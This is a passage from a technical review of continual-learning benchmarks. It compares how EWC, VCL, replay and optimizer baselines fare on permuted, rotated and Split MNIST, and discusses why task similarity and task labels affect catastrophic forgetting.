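| New labels, outputs added with each task | 25.0% (17.3%) | 20.0% (19.9%) | van de Ven and Tolias |
| New labels, all outputs present from the start | 92.0% (42.3%) | 19.8% (19.7%) | Hsu and colleagues |

Whether tasks share labels clearly matters. In van de Ven and Tolias's permuted MNIST experiments, giving each task new labels lowered EWC's accuracy from 94% to 25%, even though the images and hidden layers stayed the same.

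But labels can't be the whole explanation, because EWC also did badly on Split MNIST when every task had the same two labels, so that none was missing from any task. Images from different tasks still conflicted. A 9 looks like a 4, but 4 is the first digit of its pair and 9 is the second, so a network that has learned 4s will start the last task with the kind of confident mistake that Farquhar and Gal describe.

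Hsu and colleagues' result with all outputs present is also evidence that resemblance matters. Both benchmarks had new labels in every task, but EWC reached 92% on permuted MNIST and only 20% on Split MNIST, even though the permuted version had ten times as many classes. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the network for the permuted tasks was wider and trained for more passes with a smaller learning rate. Having all the outputs from the start probably helps because the first task then trains the network to give low scores to the 90 classes still to come, and EWC can protect the weights responsible. This helps little on Split MNIST, where raising the score for 9s tends to raise it for 4s as well.

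### Why a stronger penalty did not help

If the penalty fails only because gradients from confident mistakes outweigh its own, strengthening it should help. Farquhar and Gal tried this with VCL on the five tasks of single-head Split MNIST. They multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000, and also tried strengthening it only for the first few passes. None of this improved performance significantly. They inferred that the penalty's gradient was too small and also pointed in the wrong direction.

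That reading is sensible, but it weakens the original argument, because the ratio of the two gradients then can't explain the failure by itself. A simpler possible explanation is that class-incremental learning requires a network to distinguish classes that never appear together in training, as van de Ven and colleagues point out in their review. While the network trains on 8s and 9s, no 4 appears in any batch. A penalty can hold the weights near values that separated 4s from 5s, but those values contain no information about how a 4 differs from a 9, and multiplying the penalty by 1,000 doesn't add it. Stored examples do, which would explain why they accounted for all of VCL's success on single-head Split MNIST in Farquhar and Gal's companion paper. On permuted MNIST, VCL did well without stored examples.

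Farquhar wrote in 2022 that researchers often recognized these shortcomings, but they still use the benchmark. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) calls permuted MNIST fundamentally flawed and an unreliable indicator of continual learning ability, yet reports results on it in an appendix as a simple domain-incremental test.

### Shuffled tasks in wide networks

There is also a mathematical reason to expect shuffled tasks to interfere little with one another, even when the network is trained without a penalty. In *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, Goldfarb and Hand (2022) replaced the network with linear regression and the shuffle with a random orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the data without changing lengths or angles. A shuffle is a special case that only reorders the axes.

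Each task has $n$ examples with $p$ features, and $p$ is much larger than $n$. Training on task A from zero gives the weights $\hat\beta_A$. Training on task B from there gives

$$\hat\beta_{BA}=\hat\beta_A+\hat\beta_B-P_B\hat\beta_A$$

where $\hat\beta_B$ is the solution for task B alone and $P_B\hat\beta_A$ is the part of $\hat\beta_A$ that lies in the directions spanned by task B's examples. Training on B overwrites only that part. In a space with many more dimensions than examples, a random transformation sends task B's examples in directions almost perpendicular to task A's. The overwritten part is then small, and the newly added weights $\hat\beta_B$ hardly affect predictions on task A.

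Goldfarb and Hand proved a limit on how much the expected error $R$ on new examples of task A rises. They compared the rise with $E_0$, the error of a model that always predicts zero, and showed that with high probability

$$\frac{R(\hat\beta_{BA})-R(\hat\beta_A)}{E_0}\le 66\,\sqrt{n/p}+\frac{12}{\gamma\,p}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strong the signal in the features is compared with the noise. Quadrupling the number of features halves the first term. The constant is very loose, because that term falls below 1, the level at which the rise equals the error of the trivial model, only when there are more than 4,356 features per example. The bound is therefore better evidence for the trend than for the amount of forgetting to expect in practice.

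Their experiments with real networks show the same trend. On ten permuted tasks, they widened both hidden layers from 400 units to as many as 3,600 and trained with ordinary gradient descent. This recovered a large part of the accuracy that EWC or synaptic intelligence gained on the narrower network. A method that does well on permuted MNIST may therefore provide a benefit that a wider plain network would also provide, so the comparison should include one.

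Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the theory to partly transformed tasks. Let $\alpha$ be the share of dimensions that the transformation affects, so that $\alpha=0$ leaves the task unchanged and $\alpha=1$ corresponds to a full shuffle. If the model has vastly more dimensions than the data occupy, the worst-case expected forgetting, on a normalized scale, is

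$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

Forgetting is zero for identical tasks, rises to 0.0625 at $\alpha=0.5$, and returns to zero for a full shuffle. Half-transformed tasks share many directions but need different weights along them, whereas fully transformed tasks share almost no directions. If the data fill all the available dimensions, however, no dimensions are spare, and forgetting is $2\alpha$, which is highest for a full shuffle.

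To test this on images, Goldfarb and colleagues borrowed Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method of shuffling only a central square, and varied its size. In networks 400 units wide with no protection against forgetting, forgetting was greatest when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across, roughly a third to three quarters of the image, and full shuffles caused less. They found the same on a dataset of handwritten letters. With networks only 20 units wide for digits and 40 for letters, the peak was less pronounced, and full shuffles were about as hard as partial ones.

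This is cleaner evidence about task resemblance than the entropy test, because every task had the same labels and only the size of the shuffled square changed. The networks had no penalty, so the result can't show whether resemblance overwhelms the effect of one. But it supports the claim that permuted MNIST causes only mild forgetting in a network with spare capacity.

The theory has limits. Unlike a random rotation, a real shuffle keeps the total amount of ink in an image the same, so shuffled images always have something in common. The proofs cover only linear models and two tasks. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (2025) lists split tasks and neural networks as future work, so there is no matching formula for Split MNIST. The benefit of width may not extend far beyond such settings either. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural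 Networks* (2023) tested increasingly wide networks on a sequence of tasks and concluded that architectures used in practice are not wide enough to reduce forgetting as the theory of very wide networks predicts.

### Convolutional networks

Everything so far concerns fully connected networks, which can compensate exactly for any pixel shuffle by reordering only their first-layer weights. If $W$ is the first-layer weight matrix and $\Pi$ is the matrix that shuffles the pixels of an image $x$, then the weights $W\Pi^\top$ give the same result on the shuffled image as $W$ gives on the original, because $W\Pi^\top\Pi x=Wx$.

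A convolutional network, for many years the standard design for photographs, can't undo the shuffle because that would require different weights at each position. It slides small filters across the image, for example 5 by 5 pixels, and applies the same 25 weights everywhere. This works on natural images because neighboring pixels are related and an edge looks the same wherever it occurs. After a shuffle, the 25 pixels under a filter come from all over the original image, and two pixels that were next to each other have only about a 0.5% chance of still being neighbors.

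Convolutional networks are better suited to unshuffled digits than to shuffled ones, so when a permuted MNIST series starts with ordinary MNIST, its tasks are not equally difficult for them. Permuted MNIST then loses one of its main attractions. Goldfarb and colleagues claim equal difficulty only for fully connected networks. A low score from a convolutional network could also mean that it learned the shuffled tasks badly rather than forgot them.

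Shuffling also removes the features that a convolutional network would normally reuse from one task to the next. A filter that detects vertical strokes is useful for every digit in Split MNIST, but it detects nothing meaningful in a shuffled image. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping the original arrangement of pixels so that tasks can share features. They used a fully connected network for their permuted tasks and tested a convolutional one only on unshuffled images. A good result for EWC on permuted digits therefore does not show whether EWC can protect shared filters in a network that classifies photographs.

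### Two tasks and longer series

Fully connected networks often forget very little when there are only two permuted tasks. Pfülb and Gepperth reported this for a range of image datasets, and Goldfarb and Hand later confirmed it in their own experiments. Forgetting is clear with ten tasks, where Van de Ven and Tolias's unprotected network ended 19 points below joint training.

Part of the difference arises because final accuracy is an average over all tasks, including the last one, which the network has had no time to forget. That task makes up half of the average in a series of two and a tenth in a series of ten. If every earlier task loses 10 points, final accuracy falls by 5 points in the series of two and by 9 in the series of ten.

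The rest is real, and the linear model suggests why. Suppose each task's examples occupy 5% of the available directions, chosen at random. Training on a second task overwrites about 5% of what the weights hold for the first, measured by squared length. Each further task removes another 5% of what remains, so about 63% is left after nine new tasks ($0.95^9$). Each new task also adds weights of its own, which slightly disturb the old predictions. This extends Goldfarb and Hand's two-task model informally, and a real network won't follow the numbers closely, but it shows how losses small enough to miss after one new task can add up over nine.

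A penalty has a similar problem in a long series of tasks. Farquhar and Gal note that EWC's estimates of importance are accurate only near the weights the network had when each task ended, so they no longer apply if many later tasks move the weights far away. This is partly why Farquhar and Gal require more than two tasks for a fair test. Learning many more tasks may also require a larger network. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) describes a network that learned up to 100 permuted tasks in sequence, but each of its hidden units had as many extra sets of connections as there were tasks.

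Even two permuted tasks can cause serious forgetting, as the collapse of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' plain network showed. Training settings probably account for much of the disagreement. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) varied momentum, a common technique that carries part of each weight update into the next. Over five permuted tasks, more momentum always led to more forgetting of the first task, although momentum helps when a network learns a single task. A claim that permuted MNIST causes little forgetting should therefore include the optimizer, the number of tasks and the width of the network.

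Over series of hundreds of tasks, networks not only forget but also show the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues measured. The shuffles themselves probably don't cause this loss. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) shows that in a simplified model of an infinitely wide network, learning depends on how similar the images within a task are to one another, and a new shuffle preserves those similarities because it moves the pixels of every image in the same way. The paper attributes the decline in real networks to the effect of earlier training on their internal features, which leaves them poorly prepared for the next shuffle.

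## Is rotated MNIST a better test than permuted MNIST?

Rotated MNIST is the better test of methods that penalize weight changes. These methods do much worse on rotated digits than on digits with shuffled pixels, so testing only on permuted MNIST would miss this weakness. The choice matters less for replay methods.

A 90-degree rotation is a permutation of the pixels to a fully connected network. Most other angles also blur the image slightly, because the rotated pixels don't land exactly on the grid. A rotated task is therefore about as hard to learn on its own as a permuted one, and the two tests differ mainly in how their tasks relate to one another.

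### What a turn does to a digit

When an image turns by 10 degrees, a point ten pixels from the center moves less than two pixels. Pen strokes are usually two or three pixels wide, so most strokes still partly overlap their original positions. A network trained on upright digits should recognize many of these digits without further training and need only small changes to its weights to learn the rest. At 90 degrees, the same point moves 14 pixels, and the strokes mostly fall on different pixels.

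At 180 degrees a 6 looks like a 9, which can cause the kind of confident mistake that Farquhar and Gal describe. A network that isn't told the angle can't classify both the turned 6s and the upright 9s correctly. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues left 9s out of one of their rotation tests for this reason in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020). But 0, 1 and 8 look almost the same after a half turn, so the similarity between two tasks doesn't always fall as the angle between them grows.

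An oracle experiment gives some evidence that networks reuse what they learn at other angles. In *Using Hindsight to Anchor Past Knowledge in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Gordo and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each task, starting from a copy of the previous task's network. These networks averaged 87.5% accuracy on rotated digits and 81.4% on permuted ones, while joint training reached about 83% on both. If the two kinds of task are equally hard to learn from scratch, starting from a network trained on another rotation raised accuracy by about six percentage points more than starting from one trained on another permutation.

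Rotation also keeps neighboring pixels together, so convolutional networks can use their filters on every task.

### The two tests side by side

Chaudhry and colleagues, in their work on low-rank subspaces, ran the same methods on both tests, using rotations between 0 and 180 degrees for rotated MNIST. They used three of the 23 tasks for tuning and the other 20 for measuring results, and trained with one pass over each task's data. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation and checks each update against the average gradient of the stored examples. Forgetting is in percentage points.

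| | Permuted: accuracy | Permuted: forgetting | Rotated: accuracy | Rotated: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 50.6% | 44 | 43.1% | 55 |
| EWC | 68.4% | 25 | 43.6% | 53 |
| VCL, no stored examples | 51.8% | 44 | 48.2% | 50 |
| A-GEM | 78.3% | 15 | 60.5% | 36 |
| Replay | 79.5% | 12 | 70.9% | 24 |
| Joint baseline | 91.3% | – | 94.3% | – |

On permuted digits, EWC scored 18 points above the plain network and 17 above VCL. On rotated digits, it scored half a point above the plain network and 5 points below VCL. The network trained with EWC did learn the rotated tasks before losing accuracy on them. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives an average peak of about 94%.

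The paper on anchoring reports the same reversal between EWC and VCL, but it doesn't confirm the result independently, because the VCL figures are identical in the two papers. They match even though one paper describes tasks of 10,000 examples and the other tasks of 1,000. The EWC figures differ but are consistent with the reversal.

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and the amounts of data differ. The next table therefore shows how much of the gap between the plain network and joint training each method closed, calculated from the published accuracies. In each of the three papers, the replay methods stored about 200 examples in total. Buzzega and colleagues used 20 tasks and online EWC, a variant that keeps one running penalty instead of a separate one for each task.

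| | EWC, permuted | EWC, rotated | Replay, permuted | Replay, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues, subspaces | 44% | 1% | 71% | 54% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, anchoring | 33% | 5% | 57% | 58% |
| Buzzega and colleagues | 65% | 34% | 59% | 62% |

EWC closed a much smaller share of the gap on rotated digits than on permuted digits in every row. Replay closed a similar share on both tests in two of the papers and a somewhat smaller share on rotated digits in the third. In the anchoring paper, Chaudhry and colleagues blame EWC's weak results on the single pass over the data. More passes help EWC, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated results showed, but both tests used the same number of passes, so this can't explain the difference between them. Confident mistakes are a better explanation, since rotated digits look much more like earlier ones than permuted digits do.

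The ranking of EWC against methods that store examples can also change between the two benchmarks. *La-MAML* (Gupta, Yadav and Paull, 2020) reports results for 20 tasks of 1,000 examples each. On permuted digits, EWC reached 62.3% accuracy, while GEM, which stores examples, reached 55.4%, no better than a plain network. On rotated digits, GEM reached 67.4% and EWC 58.0%. Backward transfer was also better for EWC on permuted digits, where it lost 13 points and GEM lost 24, and better for GEM on rotated digits, where it lost 18 points and EWC lost 20.

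The number of stored examples matters here too. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiments on permuted digits, online EWC beat six of eight replay methods when the replay methods stored 200 examples, but only one when they stored 500. On rotated digits, it beat none with either memory size. A claim that EWC outperforms replay on permuted MNIST may therefore be true only when the replay memory is very small.

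Rotated and permuted MNIST give similar rankings of replay methods. With 200 stored examples, the rankings of the eight methods differed only by two swaps between neighbors. A researcher comparing two replay methods would probably learn little from adding the second test, but it could change the conclusion of a comparison between replay and regularization.

For a network with no protection against forgetting, the harder test differs between papers. Such a network scored 7 to 12 points lower on rotated MNIST than on permuted MNIST in Chaudhry and colleagues' two papers, but 27 points higher in Buzzega and colleagues' paper (67.7% against 40.7%). These results don't support a general claim that rotated MNIST is harder, although it is harder for EWC relative to the ceiling.

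### Does similarity between tasks reduce forgetting?

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that similarity between the old and new tasks reduced forgetting in one experiment and increased it in another. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two other kinds of object than when it learned two kinds of animal. But when a network had first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, training on two new kinds of object reduced its accuracy on the old objects more than on the old animals.

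Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned as well as on the images. The first network was never trained to separate animals from objects, so its features responded to both in much the same way. The second network was trained to separate them, and later training on objects had less effect on the features it used for animals.

They measure similarity by feature overlap. If $g_\mu(x)$ is the strength of the network's feature $\mu$ on image $x$, the overlap between an old image $x$ and a new image $x'$ is

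$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

In a simplified network whose features stay frozen after the first task, each training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$ by an amount proportional to this overlap and to the slope of the error on $x'$. With no overlap, the old predictions can't change. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large, but further training continues the old and causes no forgetting. Forgetting comes from tasks that use the same features but require different outputs. When Ramasesh and colleagues gradually blended one task's data into the other's, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

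Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, appear to reach a different conclusion: the more two tasks align, the greater the risk of forgetting. They compare gradients instead of features. For each image, they take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. The gradients for one task's images span a set of directions, and the smallest angle $\theta$ between the old task's directions and the new task's measures how far the tasks overlap. For a network so wide that these gradients barely change during training, and for two tasks, their bound on forgetting has the form

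$$\Delta\le\sigma^2\cos^2\theta\;r^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total squared change in the network's predictions on the old task, $\sigma$ measures how widely the old task's gradients spread along their main direction, and $r$ is a weighted measure of the errors the old network makes on the new task. The factor $\cos^2\theta$ is 1 when the tasks share a direction exactly, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

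Accounting for $r$ mostly resolves the conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues. As two tasks become nearly identical, $\cos^2\theta$ approaches 1, but $r$ approaches zero because the old network already solves most of the new task. If, for example, $\cos\theta=s$ and $r$ is proportional to $1-s$, the bound is proportional to $s^2(1-s)^2$, which peaks at $s=0.5$ and has the same shape as Goldfarb and colleagues' formula for partly transformed tasks.

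Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) used synthetic tasks in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, so they could set task similarity exactly. A small fixed network, the teacher, assigns a target output to each random input, and a student network learns to reproduce those outputs. A second teacher then supplies the second task. Feature similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, and readout similarity is the same measure for their output weights. In their simplest model, forgetting was again worst at intermediate feature similarity. They suggest that the student can use separate units for two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating two that are partly alike.

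Rotation and permutation both change which pixels make up a stroke but keep the labels the same, so they mainly reduce feature similarity and leave readout similarity high. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with fully matching readouts, peak forgetting during training was still highest at intermediate feature similarity. The match with MNIST is only approximate, because their student network had a separate output layer for each task.

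The amount of training on the second task also matters. When the two teachers had identical input weights, the student forgot quickly at first and then recovered much of what it had lost. A test with a single pass over the data could therefore end while a network is still recovering, making similar tasks look more harmful than they are after longer training.

Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) say in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that the same division into features and readouts appears in Hiratani's 2024 paper *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*. They also cite Hiratani, along with Ramasesh and colleagues, for the point that the best balance between retaining and revising knowledge need not change steadily with how the tasks are related.

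Other results limit how far the intermediate peak generalizes. Goldfarb and colleagues find it only in models with a lot of spare capacity. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) studies linear models and defines similarity as the distance between the weights that are best for each task. With two tasks, closer weights always mean less forgetting. With four tasks, forgetting can fall when the first two become less alike, if the first two share features that the last two don't use. A single similarity score for each pair of tasks is therefore not enough to predict forgetting over a series.

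Reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, also provides a counterexample. In some experiments in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), forgetting was about twice as high for the most similar tasks as for less similar ones. In another, similarity had no visible effect. The paper concludes that the effect of similarity depends on how complex the tasks are.

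The main theories all predict little lasting forgetting when two tasks are identical, or when they are unrelated and the network has enough capacity for both. Permuted MNIST tasks are nearly unrelated, while rotated MNIST tasks cover much of the range between identical and unrelated. Spare capacity may also partly explain why the plain network's results differ between papers. Buzzega and colleagues used hidden layers of 100 units, compared with 256 in Chaudhry and colleagues' networks, and included most of the MNIST training images in every task. Their network therefore probably had less spare capacity for unrelated permutations, but this is only a guess because batch sizes and tuning also differed.

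### The order of the angles

Suppose a series has 19 angles, ten degrees apart, from 0 to 180. If the angles come in rising order, the last task is at 180 degrees and the earlier tasks are on average 95 degrees away from it. If the last task is at 90 degrees, the average distance is only 50 degrees. The network trains on the same images in both cases, but in the second its most recent training is on digits at angles closer to the earlier ones. Permuted MNIST doesn't have this problem because all random shuffles are about equally unrelated.

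Korte and colleagues tested the effect of order with a teacher whose weights moved gradually along a path, much as a digit turns through successive angles. They divided the path into 50 tasks and measured the student's error on each task at the end of training. Reversing the order reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling the tasks removed it. The student's final error was higher when the teacher's weights moved farther overall.

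They also note that researchers commonly draw a new task order for each run and report only the average, which could hide large differences between runs on rotated MNIST. In Buzzega and colleagues' ten runs, the plain network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.5 points on rotated digits and 2.3 on permuted ones, as one would expect if accuracy depended partly on which angle happened to come last. But Chaudhry and colleagues also changed the order between runs, and their standard deviation on rotated digits was only about 1 point. Such differences would be much easier to explain if papers listed the angles in order, with the final accuracy at each one.

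### What rotation leaves out

Rotated MNIST applies one smooth change to one dataset and keeps the same ten labels throughout. Good results on it don't show that a network can handle new lighting, new backgrounds or new kinds of object. Buzzega and colleagues' MNIST-360 also varies the labels during training. It shows two digits at a time, such as 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, while gradually increasing the angle. In the test, the network must choose among all nine digits used. A plain network reached 19% accuracy and joint training reached 83%, a gap more than twice as wide as on their ordinary rotated test.

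## How much depends on telling the network which task it faces?

Methods that penalize weight changes can lose most of their accuracy when the network isn't told which task it faces. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiments on Split MNIST, EWC reached 98.6% accuracy when the network was told which pair of digits an image came from, and 20.0% when it had to choose among all ten digits. Permuted and rotated MNIST usually don't show this difference because every task has the same ten labels.

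### Five requirements

In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal list five requirements for a fair evaluation and illustrate them with a Mars rover that has to learn to drive on new kinds of ground without forgetting how to drive on the old ones.

1. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes mistakes new images for old classes with high confidence. New situations usually look like old ones, whereas a permuted task is like rewiring all the rover's sensors at random.
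2. All tasks should share one output layer, just as the rover uses the same motors on every kind of ground. A paper that uses separate layers should say so prominently, because they make the problem much easier.
3. The tester should not reveal the task. A rover that could always tell rock from dust could carry a separate model for each and switch between them, so it might not need continual learning at all.
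4. The network should not retrain freely on old tasks. The rover would have to drive back to the old ground first, and privacy laws may forbid keeping old data.
5. There should be more than two tasks. A rover may meet many kinds of ground, and a method that copes with one earlier task may fail with several.

Farquhar and Gal accept exceptions to their five requirements if a paper states them. For instance, a researcher with a simulator can revisit old tasks. But Farquhar and Gal knew of no regularization method that had done well in a test that met all five. The simplest such test is single-head Split MNIST, which has five tasks, one output layer and digits that resemble each other, such as 1 and 7.

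Their own experiments support some of these requirements better than others. The regularization methods still did badly when the network cycled through all five tasks five times, so allowing retraining did not make those methods look better than they were. The number of tasks mattered more. After two tasks of single-head Split MNIST, VCL with a few stored images looked as good as the best method, and it fell clearly behind only after more tasks.

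Some later papers follow these rules. *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning* (2024) tests single-head networks on more than two similar tasks, without access to old data. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, introduced "Hard" versions of permuted and Split MNIST that require a single head and limit stored data. After the five tasks of the Split version, a plain network scored 57%, VCL 64% and one of their own methods 80%. These figures are not comparable with results on choosing among ten digits, where a plain network that forgets would score about 20%. The tasks here therefore probably shared two labels, in which case guessing would score 50%.

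### The same training with two different tests

Farquhar and Gal compared five methods on Split MNIST. EWC and plain VCL use only a penalty. Another version of VCL also stores 40 images from each task and retrains on them before each test. A control uses the stored images but does not carry VCL's penalty from one task to the next. Variational generative replay (VGR) trains an image generator on each digit and adds 6,000 generated images per digit to later training.

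With a single head, EWC and plain VCL classified only the most recent pair correctly. Stored images helped VCL, but only VGR was nearly perfect, at 96%. VGR took 18 minutes, plus another 34 to train the generators, compared with about 7 minutes for VCL with stored images. A reduced version of VGR took 10 minutes in total and reached 90%, more than VCL achieved with any of the settings tested.

With a separate head for each pair of digits, all the methods did well. Separate heads change both the training and the test, so this result alone doesn't show why. Farquhar and Gal therefore ran a third version, in which they trained the network exactly as in the single-head test but set the outputs for all digits outside the correct pair to zero at test time. The methods again performed similarly.

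Training in this experiment was the same as in the test where EWC and VCL had failed, so the networks must have retained much of what they needed to distinguish the digits within each old pair, but they could no longer identify which pair an image belonged to. The experiment also shows that a method can look successful without separate heads during training if the tester reveals the task at the end.

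They repeated all three versions with larger networks on Split Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing instead of ten digits. Scores were lower, but the pattern was the same. VGR did much better than VCL in the single-head test. The methods scored similarly in the other two, though VCL without stored images was slightly worse with separate heads. Neither comparison included a plain network, so these results don't show how much any of the methods helped when the task was known.

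### Why a 1 becomes a 7

Suppose a single-head network has learned the digit pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7, and that when it is shown a 1, its output layer gives a score of 1 to the digit 0, 4 to the digit 1 and 6 to the digit 7, with negligible scores for the rest. The softmax formula turns a score $o_k$ into a probability by dividing $e^{o_k}$ by the sum of $e^{o_j}$ over all permitted answers $j$.

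| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits permitted | 1% | 12% | 88% |
| Only 0 and 1 permitted | 5% | 95% | – |

The weights and scores are the same in both rows. The network still scores 1 above 0 for this image, but it outputs 7 unless the tester excludes 7 from the possible answers.

The score for 7 is too high because the network learned 7s, which look somewhat like 1s, without seeing any 1s. Every correct answer in the fourth task was 6 or 7, so training raised those two scores and lowered the others. Single-head accuracy is the product of two quantities:

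$$P(\text{beats its partner})\times P(\text{beats the other eight}\mid\text{beats its partner})$$

If the correct digit outscores its partner for 99% of images but single-head accuracy is only 20%, then the correct digit also outscores the other eight digits in about 20% of those images. The multi-head test measures only the comparison with the partner.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested whether a more accurate penalty would solve this, since EWC and VCL only approximate what the network learned from earlier data. They first confirmed that single-head VCL barely improves on plain training on Split MNIST, while multi-head VCL does better. They then replaced VCL's simple approximation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate way to sample from the distribution over weights. On five toy tasks that required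 separating two classes of points, a small network reached 100% accuracy when it learned all the tasks together. When it learned them in sequence, the more accurate sampling did not prevent forgetting, and multi-head VCL clearly did better. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the separate heads, rather than the distribution carried over from earlier tasks, preserve what the network learned.

Their experiment shows that success with separate heads is poor evidence that a penalty has preserved what the network had learned. It does not rule out the Bayesian approach in principle, because they had to fit a simpler distribution to the samples before each new task, and they identify this step as the weak point. Farquhar adds the theoretical objection that the Bayesian argument behind these penalties assumes the same weights define the predictions for every task. Separate heads break this assumption,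 so a multi-head test needs a more complicated justification than current methods provide.

*Variational Continual Learning* (2017), which introduced VCL, tested EWC with a single head and with separate heads for each task, at penalty strengths from 1 to 10,000. EWC did better with separate heads, so the paper used that version as its baseline. This was fair to EWC, but it left the harder single-head problem out of the main comparison.

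### All three scenarios

Van de Ven and Tolias separated the effect of the task label from the effect of new classes. They used the same network for every method and tested each one in all three scenarios on Split and permuted MNIST. The replay method in this table trains a second network to generate images like those from earlier tasks, then labels each image with the old classifier's probabilities.

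| | Plain network | EWC | Generative replay | Joint baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, task-incremental | 87.2% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Split, domain-incremental | 59.2% | 64.0% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Split, class-incremental | 19.9% | 20.0% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Permuted, task-incremental | 81.8% | 94.7% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Permuted, domain-incremental | 78.5% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Permuted, class-incremental | 17.3% | 25.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

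On Split MNIST, EWC closes 92% of the gap between the plain network and joint training when the network is told which task it faces. This falls to 12% when the task is not given but the labels are shared, and to almost nothing when the network must choose among all ten digits. Replay loses only eight points across the three scenarios.

On permuted MNIST, the task label seems to make no difference to EWC unless the network also has to identify the permutation. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that they had supplied the label in the wrong place. A separate output layer for each task helps little when the difficulty is in the pixels, so they also used the label to switch off a different random set of hidden units for each task. This raised the plain network's accuracy from 81.8% to 90.4% and EWC's from 94.7% to 96.9%. Results from a multi-head network may therefore understate how useful the task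 label is.

They chose EWC's penalty strength by measuring accuracy on test images from all tasks. This breaks the rules of continual learning, as they acknowledge, but it favors EWC, which makes EWC's failure more convincing. In the class-incremental scenario, replaying even one stored example per class beat every regularization method on both benchmarks.

### Simple baselines

Hsu and colleagues asked whether published methods do better than ordinary techniques tuned with equal care. They used the same three scenarios and tried three optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. They also tested a penalty that protects all weights equally, and a simple form of replay in which half of each batch is randomly stored old images. The table shows final accuracy on Split MNIST.

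| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, Adam | 93.5% | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| Plain network, gradient descent | 98.0% | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Plain network, Adagrad | 98.1% | 58.1% | 19.8% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 98.2% | 66.0% | 22.5% |
| EWC | 97.7% | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6% | 64.8% | 19.7% |
| Simple replay | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

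When told which task it faced, a plain network trained by gradient descent matched EWC. In the domain-incremental test, switching from Adam to gradient descent gained eight points, more than the five that EWC gained over a plain network in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments. If the plain network is trained with a poor optimizer, a method can therefore appear to bring an improvement that a better optimizer alone would have brought.

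Hsu and colleagues suggest that Adagrad helps because it makes smaller updates to weights that earlier tasks used often. If $g_{s,i}$ is the gradient for weight $i$ at step $s$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update at step $t$ is

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t}g_{s,i}^2}+\epsilon}\;g_{t,i}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum includes gradients from all earlier tasks because Hsu and colleagues never reset the optimizer. It resembles the squared gradients that EWC uses to measure importance, but Adagrad only slows a weight down, while EWC also pulls it back toward its old value. Adagrad also doesn't need to know when one task ends and the next begins.

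The result is more striking on permuted MNIST, the benchmark through which EWC became known. In the domain-incremental version with ten tasks, a plain network scored 74.1% with Adam and 92.0% with Adagrad, slightly above EWC's 91.0%. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reached 91.1%. An equal penalty had failed for Kirkpatrick and colleagues, but Hsu and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength, which may explain why it worked for them. Synaptic intelligence did slightly better, at 93.9%, so estimates of each weight's importance may still have some value.

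On Split MNIST, the numbers synaptic intelligence stores for each weight take up as much memory as about 1,100 images, or 4,400 if each pixel takes one byte instead of four. Using no more extra memory than this, simple replay with 4,400 images reached 95.6% in the class-incremental test, ahead of the more complicated replay methods in the comparison. Where rules allow researchers to keep old data, storing images is a far better use of this memory than storing importance estimates.

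Task-incremental tests can still separate methods if the tests are hard enough. Hsu and colleagues combined digits, letters, clothing and photographs from five datasets into 78 two-class tasks, and revealed the task at test time. In a fully connected network, plain training reached 58% accuracy with Adam and 78% with Adagrad. Online EWC reached 82%, but only 61% with the worst penalty strength they tried. In a convolutional network, its worst setting gave 55%, below the 61% of plain training.

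### What the network knows during training

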